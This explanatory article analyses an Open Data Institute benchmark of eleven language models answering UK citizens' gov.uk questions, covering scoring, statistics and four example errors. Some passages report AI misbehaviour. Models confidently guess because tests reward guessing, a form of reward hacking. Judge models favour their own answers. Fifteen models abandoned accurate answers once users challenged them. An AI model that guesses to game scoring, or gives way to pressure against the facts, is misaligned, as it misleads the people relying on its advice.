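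On programming tasks, the ratio was 20 for GPT-5, and 1.17 and 1.34 for the two Llama 4 models. On medical conversations, which are closer to citizens' questions, it was 1.54 for GPT-5 but 0.80 and 0.71 for the Llama models, meaning that the Llama models judged their own answers more harshly than those of other models. The medical conversations had no answer key, so Pombal and colleagues used a majority vote of five models, one of them a Llama. They did not test Llama 3.1.

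Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, did test whether AI judges favour their own answers, in a different kind of experiment where the judge chose the better of two answers. Earlier studies had counted how often a judge chose its own answer when the other one was better. But a judge may choose badly because the question is hard, whoever wrote the answers. To allow for this, the researchers replaced the judge's own poor answer with another model's poor answer and measured how the judge's choices changed. Ordinary misjudgment accounted for about 90% of the apparent favouritism across all the models and tasks.

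Llama 3.1 8B's remaining preference for its own answers was 9 percentage points on questions designed to catch out common misconceptions, 7 on following general instructions, and close to zero on a multiple-choice knowledge test. On mathematics, it slightly preferred the other models' answers.

Favouritism is unlikely to have raised Llama 3.1 8B's score in the ODI's test by much. The judge never had to choose between its own answer and another model's. It also saw short, separate claims instead of whole answers, which would have made its own style harder to recognise. Pombal and colleagues found that favouritism is related to how well a judge can recognise its own style. Still, several of the eleven models' averages are within a few hundredths of each other, so even a small advantage could change Llama's place in the ranking.

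The researchers give no similar warning about Qwen3-32B, which belongs to the same family as the model that wrote the reference answers. If Qwen models tend to include the same details, Qwen3-32B's claims would match the reference answers more often than other models' claims, whichever judge marked them. The researchers could test this by having a model from another family write a second set of reference answers and scoring Qwen3-32B against both.

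## How did the eleven models score?

Without worked examples, the models' average F1@K ranged from 0.745 for Kimi K2 to 0.873 for Claude 4.5 Haiku. The table lists rounded figures from Majithia and colleagues, in order of that average. The standard deviation measures how widely a model's scores spread around its mean. Only the last column comes from the few-shot test, which used three worked examples.

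| Model | Mean | Median | Standard deviation | Abstentions | ΔK | Mean with examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 0.873 | 0.923 | 0.183 | 0.38% | +16.6 | 0.863 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.847 | 0.923 | 0.217 | 0.16% | +6.7 | 0.840 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.842 | 0.923 | 0.233 | 0.71% | +8.4 | 0.797 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.829 | 0.923 | 0.245 | 0.00% | +6.6 | 0.860 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.815 | 0.897 | 0.226 | 0.80% | +5.4 | 0.803 |
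| GPT-5.2 | 0.810 | 0.956 | 0.329 | 0.20% | +14.2 | 0.820 |
| o3 | 0.810 | 0.960 | 0.333 | 0.20% | +14.0 | 0.780 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.797 | 0.933 | 0.309 | 0.22% | +11.8 | 0.754 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.787 | 0.938 | 0.319 | 0.60% | +7.5 | 0.800 |
| GPT-4o | 0.786 | 0.927 | 0.320 | 0.40% | +8.5 | 0.797 |
| Kimi K2 | 0.745 | 0.857 | 0.269 | 1.37% | +5.7 | 0.799 |

### Most answers scored well, but some scored very badly

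Four of the models had a median score of 0.923. An answer gets that score if six in every seven of its claims are supported and it has at least as many supported claims as the reference answer has facts. On the same basis, Kimi K2's median corresponds to three supported claims in four, and o3's to twelve in thirteen. So a typical answer from any of the models agreed closely with the reference answer, if the judge model's marking was accurate.

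Every model's mean score is lower than its median, which happens when a minority of very low scores pulls the mean down. For example, if nine answers score 0.95 and a tenth scores 0, the median is 0.95 but the mean is 0.855, with a standard deviation of 0.285.

The published figures imply that most of GPT-5.2's answers scored high, but at least one in ten scored below 0.5. The middle half of its scores spans less than 0.1 and includes the median of 0.956, so at least three-quarters of them were 0.86 or higher. But scores can't go below 0 or above 1, so a standard deviation of 0.33 is possible only if a fair number were far from the mean. If 14% of the answers had scored 0 and the rest 0.94, the mean and standard deviation would be almost exactly the published ones.

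The Open Data Institute calls the models unreliable because of this minority of bad answers. It says in the press release that all the models showed "extremely high variance", but this hides a large difference between them. At most about 4% of Claude's answers can have scored 0, compared with at most 13% or 14% for each of OpenAI's models.

The five OpenAI models have the five highest medians, but their means rank only sixth to tenth. Apparently they did better than the others on a typical question but failed badly more often. Oddly, this is as true of GPT-OSS-20B, which is small enough to run on a good home computer, as it is of GPT-5.2, so some of the very low scores may have a technical cause. One possible cause is that the researchers limited every answer to 1,024 tokens (pieces of words), and models such as o3 that write out their reasoning first could have used up much of that before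 answering. But GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 don't work that way, so the limit can't be the whole explanation. Someone would have to read the lowest-scoring answers to see how many were actually wrong.

The test didn't measure whether a model gives different answers when people ask it the same question twice, which the ODI's description of the models as "inconsistent" could suggest. Each model answered each question once in each condition, so the spread in its scores shows how much they varied from question to question. The researchers also set the models' temperature, which controls how random their choice of words is, to zero. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, advises against lowering the temperature just to reduce noise, because this changes the model's behaviour and can increase the spread between questions. A chatbot running at a higher temperature could give a different share of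 bad answers.

### Which differences could be due to chance?

A different set of questions would have produced slightly different averages. The usual measure of this uncertainty is the standard error, the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of questions. It is about 0.002 for Claude, which answered 7,355 questions, and between 0.014 and 0.015 for the four OpenAI models that answered only 500. The paper doesn't give plausible ranges for the averages, but going roughly two standard errors either way gives 0.868 to 0.877 for Claude and 0.759 to 0.815 for GPT-4.1.

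Miller calculates the standard error of the gap between two models by squaring each model's standard error, adding the squares and taking the square root. A gap of less than about twice that figure could easily be chance. By this test, Claude's first place is secure and Kimi K2's last place is fairly secure, but much of the order in between is uncertain. GPT-5.2, o3 and Gemini 3 Flash are too close to separate, as are the two Llama models.

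Majithia and colleagues write that the ChatGPT and Llama families improved continually over time. But GPT-5.2's average is only 0.024 higher than that of the much older GPT-4o, with a standard error of about 0.02 on the difference. The two Llama models are 0.004 apart, and they also differ in size, so even a clear gap would not have shown that newer models do better. When the models were given examples, the larger Llama was well ahead of the smaller one, but o3 scored lower than GPT-4o.

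Comparing two models question by question is more sensitive because it removes the variation that comes from some questions being harder for both. If the scores of GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 had a correlation of 0.5, the standard error of their gap would fall from about 0.02 to 0.0145. That still wouldn't be enough to establish an improvement, although a stronger correlation might. Readers can't do this calculation because the paper contains only summary figures.

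Eleven models also make 55 pairs, so at the usual 5% threshold two or three pairs would appear to differ by chance even if all the models were equally good. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) describes a way to test several models together. Miller's question-by-question comparison is the two-model case of this method.

These standard errors are probably too small, because they were calculated as if the questions were independent. Qwen wrote several questions from each gov.uk page, and a model that doesn't know a rule may get all of them wrong. On one reading-comprehension test with many questions per passage, Miller found that accounting for this kind of grouping tripled the standard error. The effect here should be smaller, because the first public part of the dataset has between two and three questions per page. Even if Claude got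 either all or none of each page's questions right, its standard error would rise only to between 0.003 and 0.004.

### Did small models match large ones?

Llama 3.1 8B had an average score of 0.842, against 0.787 for GPT-4.1, a gap of almost four standard errors. Qwen3-32B was ahead of GPT-4.1 by nearly three standard errors. The ODI's press release understates these differences in average score when it says that smaller models often gave "comparable results at a lower cost" compared with large proprietary models such as ChatGPT 4.1.

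Llama 3.1 8B had a higher average score than GPT-4.1 because fewer of its answers scored very badly. But GPT-4.1 had the higher median, so its typical answer was slightly better. Llama 3.1 8B also marked its own answers, although any advantage from that was probably small.

The models may not have answered the same questions either. The researchers say they drew the 500 questions for OpenAI's models from "the full dataset", while the other models answered the first of its three public parts. They also spread the 500 across the 16 domains. If they took a similar number from each, small domains would count for more in GPT-4.1's average than in Llama's. If the 500 questions all come from the first part, the researchers could compare all the models on the same questions by publishing the other models' averages on those 500, without rerunning any tests.

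The real uncertainty may be larger than the formula gives. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites Messing's finding that the standard errors in typical evaluations of language models are 40% to 60% too small. If that applied here, the 0.055 gap between Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4.1 would have a standard error between 0.024 and 0.036, and could be due to chance.

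The press release's word "comparable" is therefore fair, but "better" would go too far. The two Llama models' scores also support "comparable", because both models answered the same 7,355 questions. The larger one has nearly nine times as many parameters but scored only 0.004 higher without examples. Size did matter with examples, where the larger model's lead grew to 0.043.

Computer Weekly dropped the version number and compared smaller models with "large, closed-source models such as ChatGPT". The evidence that smaller models did better is weaker for GPT-5.2, the newest OpenAI model in the test. Qwen3-32B's lead of 0.018 over it could easily be due to chance, and the Llama models' leads are only a little over two standard errors. Majithia and colleagues also write that Qwen3-32B had the highest median of all in the few-shot test, but GPT-5.2, o3 and GPT-4.1 had higher medians on the 500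 questions they answered. Qwen3-32B's median was the highest only among the seven models that answered all 7,355 questions.

OpenAI has not published the sizes of its four closed models, so nobody outside the company can say exactly how much larger they are. Anthropic and Google market the other two closed models, Claude 4.5 Haiku and Gemini 3 Flash, as fast and cheap. The test therefore provides little evidence of how small models compare with either company's largest ones. The paper doesn't compare prices, although lower cost is half of the ODI's claim.

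### Did worked examples make the models less accurate?

According to the press release, models that saw examples "spoke less and became less accurate". This is true of five of the eleven.

| With three examples, the model | Models |
|---|---|
| Made fewer claims and scored lower | Claude 4.5 Haiku, Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-OSS-20B, Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.3 70B |
| Made fewer claims and scored higher | GPT-5.2 |
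| Made more claims and scored higher | GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, Kimi K2, Qwen3-32B |
| Made more claims and scored lower | o3 |

The paper's results show that o3 was the model that made more claims and scored lower, but the text wrongly names GPT-5.2. GPT-5.2's ΔK fell from 14.2 to 12.5, and its average rose by 0.01.

The average score across all eleven models hardly changed, from 0.813 to 0.810. Most of the individual changes were also small. The changes for the four OpenAI models tested on 500 questions could all be due to chance, and Claude's drop of 0.01 is too small to matter to a user. Four models' scores changed substantially. Llama 3.1 8B fell by 0.045 and GPT-OSS-20B by 0.043, while Kimi K2 rose by 0.054 and Qwen3-32B by 0.031.

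The press release also says that accuracy dropped when researchers experimented with "forcing models to be more concise and direct". The paper describes no separate experiment of this kind. The researchers changed only whether the models saw examples, and the printed instructions already included a request for "a concise, factual response". Each of the three example answers has more than 600 characters, while the reference answers average about 500. Testing whether shorter answers are less accurate would require asking for several different lengths and keeping everything else the same.

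Even for the five models that fit the description, a lower score may reflect missing facts rather than more mistakes. Suppose a reference answer has ten facts. An answer with 15 supported claims out of 18 scores 0.91, because 15 is more than enough for full recall. A shorter answer with 9 supported claims out of 11 scores 0.86. The share of unsupported claims is almost the same in both, but the shorter answer loses marks for coverage. Majithia and colleagues publish only the combined score, so readers can't tell whether these five models got more wrong or left more out.

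The ODI's explanation is that models told to say less bring in information from across the web instead of concentrating on government sources. But the test does not trace where a model's information came from. It counts a claim as unsupported if the claim is missing from Qwen's short reference answer, even if it appears on gov.uk.

### Long answers and very few abstentions

On average, the models made nearly ten more claims per answer than the reference answers had facts. Claude was the wordiest, with almost 17 more. Majithia and colleagues say its longest answers contained tables and repeated or loosely related information. If the printed instructions applied in both conditions, the researchers had asked Claude to be concise.

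To support its view that long answers are a general problem, the ODI cites *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026). Borisov, Gröger and colleagues gave 76 models 304 prompts that need only a very short reply, such as "Who wrote 1984?", and counted the characters each model wrote beyond the shortest adequate answer. In that test, o3 and GPT-5.2 were among the ten least wordy models, but in the ODI's they were the wordiest after Claude. Both results can be right, because a model's wordiness depends a great deal on the kind of question. On simple factual questions, each model typically added fewer than 50 characters, which doesn't show how much it would write about applying for a benefit.

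Kimi K2's relatively short answers look more like a matter of style than the lack of knowledge that Majithia and colleagues infer from them. Borisov and colleagues tested 76 models on questions that almost any model can answer, and a version of Kimi K2 was the second least wordy. In the ODI's test, Gemini 3 Flash had an even lower ΔK than Kimi K2 but scored considerably higher.

The ODI team cite *Verbosity ≠ Veracity*, in which Zhang, Das and Zhang (2024) gave 14 models questions with correct answers of at most three words and told them to be as brief as possible. When a model used more words than it needed, it was usually less accurate and less certain. On questions about research papers, its wordy answers contained 28 percentage points less of the correct answer than its brief ones. Wordiness might be a useful warning sign in short factual answers, but it is hard to apply this test to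 an explanation of how to register a death, which needs several sentences.

The ODI's results don't show the same pattern. Claude gave the longest answers and had the highest average score and the smallest spread. Across the eleven models, the correlation between ΔK and average score is 0.38, but without Claude it is close to zero. Majithia and colleagues call the relationship "indeterminate". A better test would be to compare each model's long answers with its short ones, as Zhang and colleagues did.

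Without examples, the models abstained on about 275 of 53,485 questions, or about 0.5%. The classifier used to detect abstentions has a false alarm rate of about 0.67%, and Majithia and colleagues conclude that only Kimi K2, at 1.37%, clearly abstained more often than false alarms would explain.

If the false alarm rate applied to every model, the classifier would have wrongly flagged about 49 of Qwen3-32B's 7,355 answers as abstentions, but it flagged none. The true rate must be much lower for at least some models, so a few of the other models' abstentions may have been real. Abstentions were still rare. Kimi K2 abstained on about 100 of the 7,355 questions, and counting all of those as zeros would lower its average only from 0.745 to 0.735.

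The abstention rate rose for eight of the eleven models when the prompt included examples. Claude's abstentions went from about 28 to 112, although all three examples in the printed prompt answer the question. The researchers had expected examples to increase abstentions but don't explain why.

Since gov.uk answers practically every question in the set, a low abstention rate isn't a fault in itself. It's more useful to compare abstentions with the number of bad answers. GPT-5.2 scored below 0.5 on about 50 or more of its 500 questions and abstained on one. If most of those low scores reflect real mistakes, the ODI is right that the model should have said "I don't know" much more often.

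### Are the scores plausible?

Claude's high scores are hard to reconcile with its long answers, because the judge must have accepted 20 or more claims, and a reference answer of about ten facts could hardly support that many. Ten is an estimate, but it is consistent with the three reference answers that Majithia and colleagues print. Counted by hand, these have about 8 facts for the tax refund, 12 for the theory test and 5 for pest control. The software usually finds two or three more than a person does, so a typical reference answer might have ten or eleven.

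At its median score, Claude would have about 23 supported claims for those ten facts. GPT-5.2 and o3 have the same problem, with about 22 each.

A different estimate of the number of facts would not solve the problem. The average reference answer would need about 100 facts for each of Claude's supported claims to match a separate one. A more cautious calculation from Claude's mean score still gives more than 50. Reference answers are about 500 characters long, so each fact would average ten characters or fewer.

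The judge may have been lenient, or the software may have split the models' answers much more finely than the reference answers. Either would raise the scores of wordy models most, because extra claims that pass as supported make full recall easy to reach. Claude's lead could therefore be partly due to the length of its answers. The researchers could check this by publishing the number of reference facts and the judge's verdicts for a few hundred answers.

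### No results by subject

The paper doesn't break down scores by area of government, although Majithia and colleagues say one purpose of the benchmark is to identify the areas in which models do and don't give accurate information. It also doesn't break them down by type of question, by the persona's age or education, or by country within the UK.

Computer Weekly reported that quality varied "particularly for specialised or less-common queries". That is plausible, because training data contains less text about obscure rules, but the published results don't confirm it. The paper also describes the models' failures as "unpredictable", which is hard to establish without checking whether they cluster in certain subjects.

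The researchers already have enough answers from seven of the models to compare scores by domain. The first public part contains an average of about 460 questions per domain, which would put the standard error of Claude's score for a typical domain below 0.01. For GPT-5.2, with about 31 questions per domain, the standard error would be about 0.06, too large to distinguish most domains from one another. A breakdown by domain would be more useful to a government department than the overall ranking, because it would show which of its pages the models score lowest on.

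## What did the models get wrong, and why?

Majithia and colleagues include none of the models' wrong answers in their paper. The only published examples are four that the Open Data Institute describes in its press release, which come from three of the eleven models. Official guidance covers all four subjects, so readers can check what each model got wrong and what someone relying on the answer could have lost.

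### Guardian's Allowance

Guardian's Allowance is a tax-free benefit for people bringing up a child whose parents have died. GPT-OSS-20B told someone in this position that they could claim only if they were the guardian of a child who had died. It added that they couldn't claim if they received other benefits for the child.

The second statement is close to the reverse of the rule, because claimants must be entitled to another benefit, Child Benefit, for the child. HMRC's *Claiming Guardian's Allowance* (2025) adds that the claimant's income and savings make no difference. In some cases only one parent needs to have died, for example if the claimant has made reasonable efforts to find the other and failed.

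Anyone who believed the answer would probably not claim Guardian's Allowance. The first mistake may do less harm than the second, because many people would notice that an allowance for raising a child who has died makes no sense. The second sounds plausible, since one benefit often does reduce another. Guardian's Allowance is unusual because it doesn't count as income for Universal Credit or towards the cap on a household's total benefits.

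### Adding a parent to a birth certificate

Llama 3.1 8B answered that a court order was essential to add an ex-partner's name to a child's birth certificate. The General Register Office, which keeps the records for England and Wales, explains the procedure in *How to apply for a birth re-registration to add the father’s details*. If the parents have never been married or in a civil partnership with each other, they have three options:

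- Both parents go to the register office.
- One parent goes, with a formal declaration from the other acknowledging that he or she is a parent.
- One parent goes, with a court order or a Parental Responsibility Agreement.

The third option is mainly for cases where one parent won't co-operate. Re-registration is free, and East Sussex County Council's *Re-registering a birth* lists a new certificate at £12.50. A couple who followed the model's advice could start a court case when they only needed to fill in a form.

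They might also give up on re-registering the birth. According to Child Law Advice's *When must a child's birth be registered?*, an unmarried father normally gains parental responsibility, meaning a parent's legal rights and duties, when he re-registers the birth with his name on it. If the prospect of getting a court order put him off, he would have to gain parental responsibility another way or go without it.

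The press release doesn't mention whether the ex-partner was willing to help. If they weren't, a court order may have been the realistic route, which would make the model's answer more accurate than it looks.

### A maternity grant in the wrong country

Qwen3-32B told a pregnant woman that the Sure Start Maternity Grant was available in Scotland. The grant is a single payment of £500 for people on certain benefits, usually for a first child. Gov.uk's *Sure Start Maternity Grant* tells people in Scotland that they can't get it and should apply for the Pregnancy and Baby Payment instead.

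The Scottish payment is larger. It is now £796.65 for a first child and £398.35 for each later one, according to mygov.scot, the Scottish public services website. A mother can apply from the end of the 24th week of pregnancy until the baby is six months old.

A woman in Scotland who applied for the Sure Start grant by mistake would lose only time if she applied early. But both schemes stop taking claims when the baby is six months old, so if she applied near that deadline, she could be too late for the Scottish payment by the time she was refused. A woman expecting her second child might read that the Sure Start grant is usually for first children, conclude that she could get nothing, and not apply for either.

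### A charity's tax deadline

Qwen3-32B also told a small charity to follow the standard Self Assessment deadline, which for online returns is 31 January after the end of the tax year. The ODI criticised the model for not asking what legal form the charity took. According to gov.uk's *Charities and tax*, a charity that is a trust uses Self Assessment, but one that is a limited company or an unincorporated association (a group with no separate legal identity) completes a Company Tax Return. Either way, a charity with no tax to pay needs to complete a return only if HMRC asks for one, so many small charities may have no deadline to meet.

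A Company Tax Return is due 12 months after the accounting period ends, and any tax is usually due nine months and one day after it ends, according to *Company Tax Returns*. If a charitable company whose year ended on 31 December 2025 waited until 31 January 2027 to file and pay, its return would be a month late, with a £200 penalty, and any tax would be four months late. If its year ended on 31 March 2026, the return would be two months early, but any tax would still be 30 days late. In either case, a Self Assessment return would be the wrong form.

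### What the four errors have in common

The benefits, procedures and deadlines in these answers all exist, but the models were wrong about whom they apply to or under what conditions. GPT-OSS-20B garbled one condition and reversed another, and Llama 3.1 8B presented one of three options as a requirement. Qwen3-32B applied a rule from the rest of the UK to Scotland, and then gave the charity an answer that depended on a fact it didn't have. Mistakes like these are harder to spot than an invented benefit, because someone who searches for the name will find a genuine gov.uk page and would have to read the conditions to see the problem.

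The model's failure to ask about the charity's legal form differs from the other three errors because the benchmark gave models little reason to ask questions. Each model had a single turn, and the printed instructions were to give an answer. If the model had only asked about the legal form, its reply would have contained no claims that the judge could match with the reference answer. But it could have given both deadlines without asking, and explained which kind of charity each applies to, much as gov.uk does.

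The Open Data Institute doesn't report how many errors of each kind it found, so its results don't show whether reversed conditions are common or whether models get Scottish questions wrong more often than English ones. It chose these four answers from about 107,000 and describes them without giving their scores or printing the full questions or replies. Because F1@K gives every claim the same weight, the maternity grant answer could have scored above 0.9 if everything else in it matched the reference.

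All four errors come from three small open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The largest, Qwen3-32B, has about 32 billion parameters. The press release calls one of them "Chat GPT-OSS-20B", which could suggest that ChatGPT gave the answer about Guardian's Allowance. There are no published examples from Claude, Gemini or GPT-5.2, although GPT-5.2 must have given some very low-scoring answers too.

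### Answering from memory

The models had no search tool, so they depended on what they had learned in training, and smaller models usually retain less. In 2024, OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* reported that the company's small models answered fewer short factual questions correctly than its large ones, and suggested that the small models knew less about the world. This may partly explain the four errors, but it can't explain the ODI's overall results, because Llama 3.1 8B had a higher average score than GPT-4.1.

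OpenAI researchers and a colleague at Georgia Tech have a more general explanation of why models state false things with confidence, which is often called hallucination. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues begin with pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns to imitate a huge collection of text. They imagine giving the model a mixture of valid and false statements, half of each, and using the probabilities it assigns to sort them. They then prove that its rate of errors when it writes has a lower limit:

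error rate when writing ≥ 2 × error rate when sorting − V/E − δ

V/E is the number of valid answers to a question divided by the number of false ones, so it is small when there are many ways to be wrong. The last term, δ, measures how poorly the model's probabilities match its training text, and is usually small after pretraining. When both terms are small, a model that sorts 10% of statements wrongly will get roughly 20% or more of what it writes wrong.

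Sorting true statements from false ones is hardest when the facts follow no pattern, as with birthdays. Kalai and colleagues show that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there only once, a model fresh from pretraining should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Many government rules are arbitrary in the same way. A model could not work out from other facts about maternity that a maternity grant is £500, or that it isn't available in Scotland.

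However, the theory fits the ODI's examples only loosely. Councils, charities and newspapers write about these benefits, so the basic rules must appear many times in the training text. The proof also assumes that this text contains no errors. Kalai and colleagues discuss faulty text separately, as "garbage in, garbage out", and note that models have repeated mistakes from their training data.

The ODI plausibly attributes the errors to the mix of official and unofficial sources that models draw on, but official sources can also disagree. The Scottish Government's *Best Start Grant* page gives the Pregnancy and Baby Payment for a first child as £754.65, Falkirk Council's page of the same name gives £767.50, and mygov.scot gives £796.65. These are probably the rates for three successive years. A model trained only on official websites could still give the wrong amount unless it also learned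 which page was current.

Other errors come from rules that change after a model's training has ended. For example, the penalty for a late Company Tax Return was £100 at the time of the ODI's test and rose to £200 for returns due on or after 1 April 2026, according to *Increases to Corporation Tax late filing penalties*.

Recent changes don't explain the maternity grant error, though. Scotland replaced the Sure Start grant in December 2018, according to Mental Health & Money Advice's *Best Start Grant*, about seven years before the test. The published evidence doesn't show whether Qwen3-32B learned from older pages that were correct when written, or learned about the grant but not the exception for Scotland.

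### Why models guess instead of saying "I don't know"

A model that doesn't know an answer could say so instead of giving a wrong one. Kalai and colleagues argue that models rarely do so because most tests reward guessing. A typical test gives one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong one or "I don't know", so a guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, more than admitting ignorance. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth gave partial credit. Tests that mark answers simply right or wrong also don't reward asking for clarification, which is what the charity needed.

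OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a web post about this research, uses the results of two of the company's models on SimpleQA, its test of short factual questions, to illustrate the problem.

| | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 22% | 24% |
| Wrong | 26% | 75% |
| No specific answer | 52% | 1% |

A ranking by correct answers puts o4-mini slightly ahead, although it was wrong almost three times as often.

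Kalai and colleagues propose adding penalties to existing tests and stating them in the instructions. If a wrong answer loses nine points, for example, guessing improves a model's expected score only when its confidence is above 90%. They published a later version in *Nature* in May 2026 as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*.

This pressure also comes from training models on people's ratings of their answers. According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), raters often prefer a confident, fluent answer to a hedged one. Majithia and colleagues suggest that companies also have a commercial motive, because they may lose business if their models are visibly fallible. They offer no direct evidence for this, but it fits with OpenAI's complaint that rankings favour models that guess.

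*Incentives or Ontology?* (2025) disputes that incentives are the main cause of hallucination. It argues that hallucination results from the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, and that incentives affect only how it appears. On this view, only an additional component outside the model can remove hallucination. But this reply underplays half of the original argument, since Kalai and colleagues also hold that pretraining produces errors whatever the tests reward. OpenAI's figures also suggest that training can greatly change the number of confident mistakes, although the two models may differ in other ways.

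Another objection is mathematical. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites a proof by Xu and colleagues that every language model must hallucinate on some inputs. Kalai and colleagues answer such claims with the counterexample of a program that looks up answers to a fixed list of questions, does sums, and replies "I don't know" to everything else. Both can be right if declining to answer doesn't count as an error. A useful assistant has to answer many more questions than that program, but it could still decline some.

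To do that, it needs some sign of when it is likely to be wrong. *The System Hallucination Scale* also cites research by Kadavath and colleagues in which larger models' confidence matched their accuracy reasonably well on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions. That is encouraging, but these questions are much simpler than explaining who can claim a benefit. OpenAI found that GPT-4's confidence matched its accuracy well after pretraining, but less well after later training.

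It is still hard to say how far the incentive to guess explains a particular mistake. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) points out that Kalai and colleagues name both missing knowledge and the reward for guessing as causes, but don't separate them by experiment. The ODI's test doesn't separate them either. If GPT-OSS-20B had confidently learned the wrong rule about Guardian's Allowance, being more willing to say "I don't know" wouldn't have helped.

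Repeating a question could provide some evidence of whether a model is guessing. When Kalai and colleagues asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to reply only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates, which suggests guessing. Anyone can download the three models behind the ODI's examples and try the same test, with the randomness turned up so that their answers can vary. If a model gave the same wrong answer every time, it would more likely be repeating something it had learned.

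The ODI's scoring didn't reward guessing. Abstentions didn't affect a model's average, so a model would have scored higher by declining the questions it was likely to get wrong. But the instructions didn't explain this or mention declining as an option, and the answers to nearly all the questions are on gov.uk. These two features of the test could partly explain the low abstention rate, whatever the models' training had rewarded.

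### Do shorter answers draw less on gov.uk?

The Open Data Institute also argues that models give less priority to gov.uk when they have to be brief. Its evidence is that five models made fewer claims and scored lower after seeing worked examples. It did not trace the models' sources, so this remains a hypothesis.

Llama 3.1 8B's median score fell from 0.923 to 0.889 when it was given examples. The supported share of its claims may have fallen from six in seven to four in five, as the ODI's explanation predicts. But the median could also have fallen if that share stayed the same but the model's shorter answers covered less of the reference.

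GPT-OSS-20B fits the ODI's explanation less well. Its average score also fell, but its scores became more spread out and its median hardly moved, from 0.933 to 0.931. Its typical answer therefore agreed with the reference about as closely as before, and a larger number of very bad answers lowered the average. A general shift away from gov.uk should have lowered the median too.

The worked examples may also have encouraged unsupported claims. They mix official rules with practical tips, such as taking screenshots of childcare account statements and contacting the council before enforcement letters arrive. A model that copied this style would add its own tips. Many would be missing from the reference answers, and the judge should reject those even if they were sensible.

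The researchers could test the ODI's explanation with the data they have by checking the claims that the judge rejected against the full gov.uk page. If the ODI is right, the share of these claims that are missing from gov.uk or contradicted by it should be larger in shorter answers. Tracing the claims to other websites would be much harder, since it would require access to each model's training data.

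## Do the chatbots people use make the same mistakes?

Researchers who tested newer models and commercial chatbots saw some of the same mistakes the ODI found, especially out-of-date rules and rules applied to the wrong part of the country. It is much harder to say how often people come across these mistakes, because the ODI's test differed from ordinary use in ways that could make a model look better or worse.

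### How the test differed from ordinary use

Majithia and colleagues sent each question through an application programming interface (API), which software developers use to access a model. Each exchange consisted of one question and one reply. In the printed instructions, they also gave the model the role of an assistant that advises UK citizens and a description of the person asking.

| Condition | The ODI's test | Ordinary use | Likely effect on the test's scores |
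|---|---|---|---|
| Web search | None described | Common | Lower |
| Length of reply | At most 1,024 tokens, about 750 words | Usually a looser limit | Lower, if it cut answers short |
| Details of the person | Came with the question | Whatever the person mentions | Higher |
| Instructions | Rely on UK government advice | The company's own | Higher |
| Wording of the question | Complete and answerable from gov.uk | Often vague | Higher |
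| Conversation | One question, one reply | Follow-up questions | Could go either way |

The personal details probably helped most with rules that differ between the UK's four nations, because those details included the country where the person lived. A woman in Glasgow who asks a chatbot about maternity grants may not think to mention where she lives. The chatbot may have that information from her location or an earlier conversation, but otherwise it has to ask or guess.

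The ODI instructed the models to rely on government advice, which few people would tell a chatbot to do. A model without web search can't look anything up, but the instruction may steer it towards the official material in its training text, of which there is probably plenty. Majithia and colleagues point to an earlier ODI experiment in which models often cited gov.uk when answering citizen queries.

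But the tested models couldn't search the web, which is the most important reason chatbots might do better. When the penalty for a late Company Tax Return doubled in April 2026, a model trained before then would have given the old figure from memory. A chatbot that opened the current gov.uk page could have given the new one.

But a chatbot that searches can also find the wrong page. *Reading today's headlines through AI*, from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), describes an audit of 12,600 answers that six commercial chatbots gave to questions about the news. One question asked what share of the world's merchant sailors are Indian. The BBC Hindi article behind the question gave 7%, but a chatbot found an English-language industry site that gave 10–12%, and answered 10%. Similarly, a chatbot asked about Scotland's Pregnancy and Baby Payment could take an old rate from a council's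 page.

The sources a chatbot uses also depend on what its company is able or allowed to copy. In the same audit, 28.5% of Grok 4's answers included a link to the BBC, compared with 0.2% of GPT-5's and none of Claude 4.5 Sonnet's. The Stanford researchers think the BBC's copying rules and licensing deals almost certainly explain the difference. Gov.uk lets anyone reuse its text, so copying restrictions should be less of an obstacle for citizens' questions.

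Follow-up messages can correct a chatbot's mistake, but they can also lead it to abandon a correct answer. The small charity in the ODI's example could have told the chatbot its legal form in a second message, and might then have got the right tax deadline. However, IBTimes UK's *All 15 AI Models Eventually Agreed with False Climate Claims* (2026) reports on research, backed by UNESCO and University College London, in which all 15 models abandoned accurate answers about climate change after users challenged them. The ODI's test could not detect this weakness because nobody replied to the models' answers.

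### Newer models

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all released newer models since the ODI tested GPT-5.2, Claude 4.5 Haiku and Gemini 3 Flash. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o3, which the ODI also tested, were already old at the time. The most direct way to find out whether current models do better would be to update the reference answers to match gov.uk and run the benchmark on them.

American research on voting suggests that simple factual errors can quickly become rarer. Between autumn 2025 and winter 2026, the States United Democracy Center, an elections nonprofit, collected nearly 1,000 answers from ChatGPT and Google's AI to common questions about registering, voting by post, election dates and candidates. In follow-up tests covering Arizona, Pennsylvania and Michigan, the error rates of both systems fell to zero, according to CyberScoop, a cybersecurity news site.

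Although the answers had become more accurate, States United's *AI and Elections* describes them as incomplete and inconsistent. When the researchers asked who was standing in the primary elections for state governor, ChatGPT gave an incomplete list 88.9% of the time. Fewer than half of the answers included a link to the state's election website, which the researchers consider the most useful thing an answer can contain.

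A newer model may also do no better on citizen queries. In the ODI's results, GPT-5.2's small lead over the much older GPT-4o could have been due to chance.

### Does it matter that researchers use an API?

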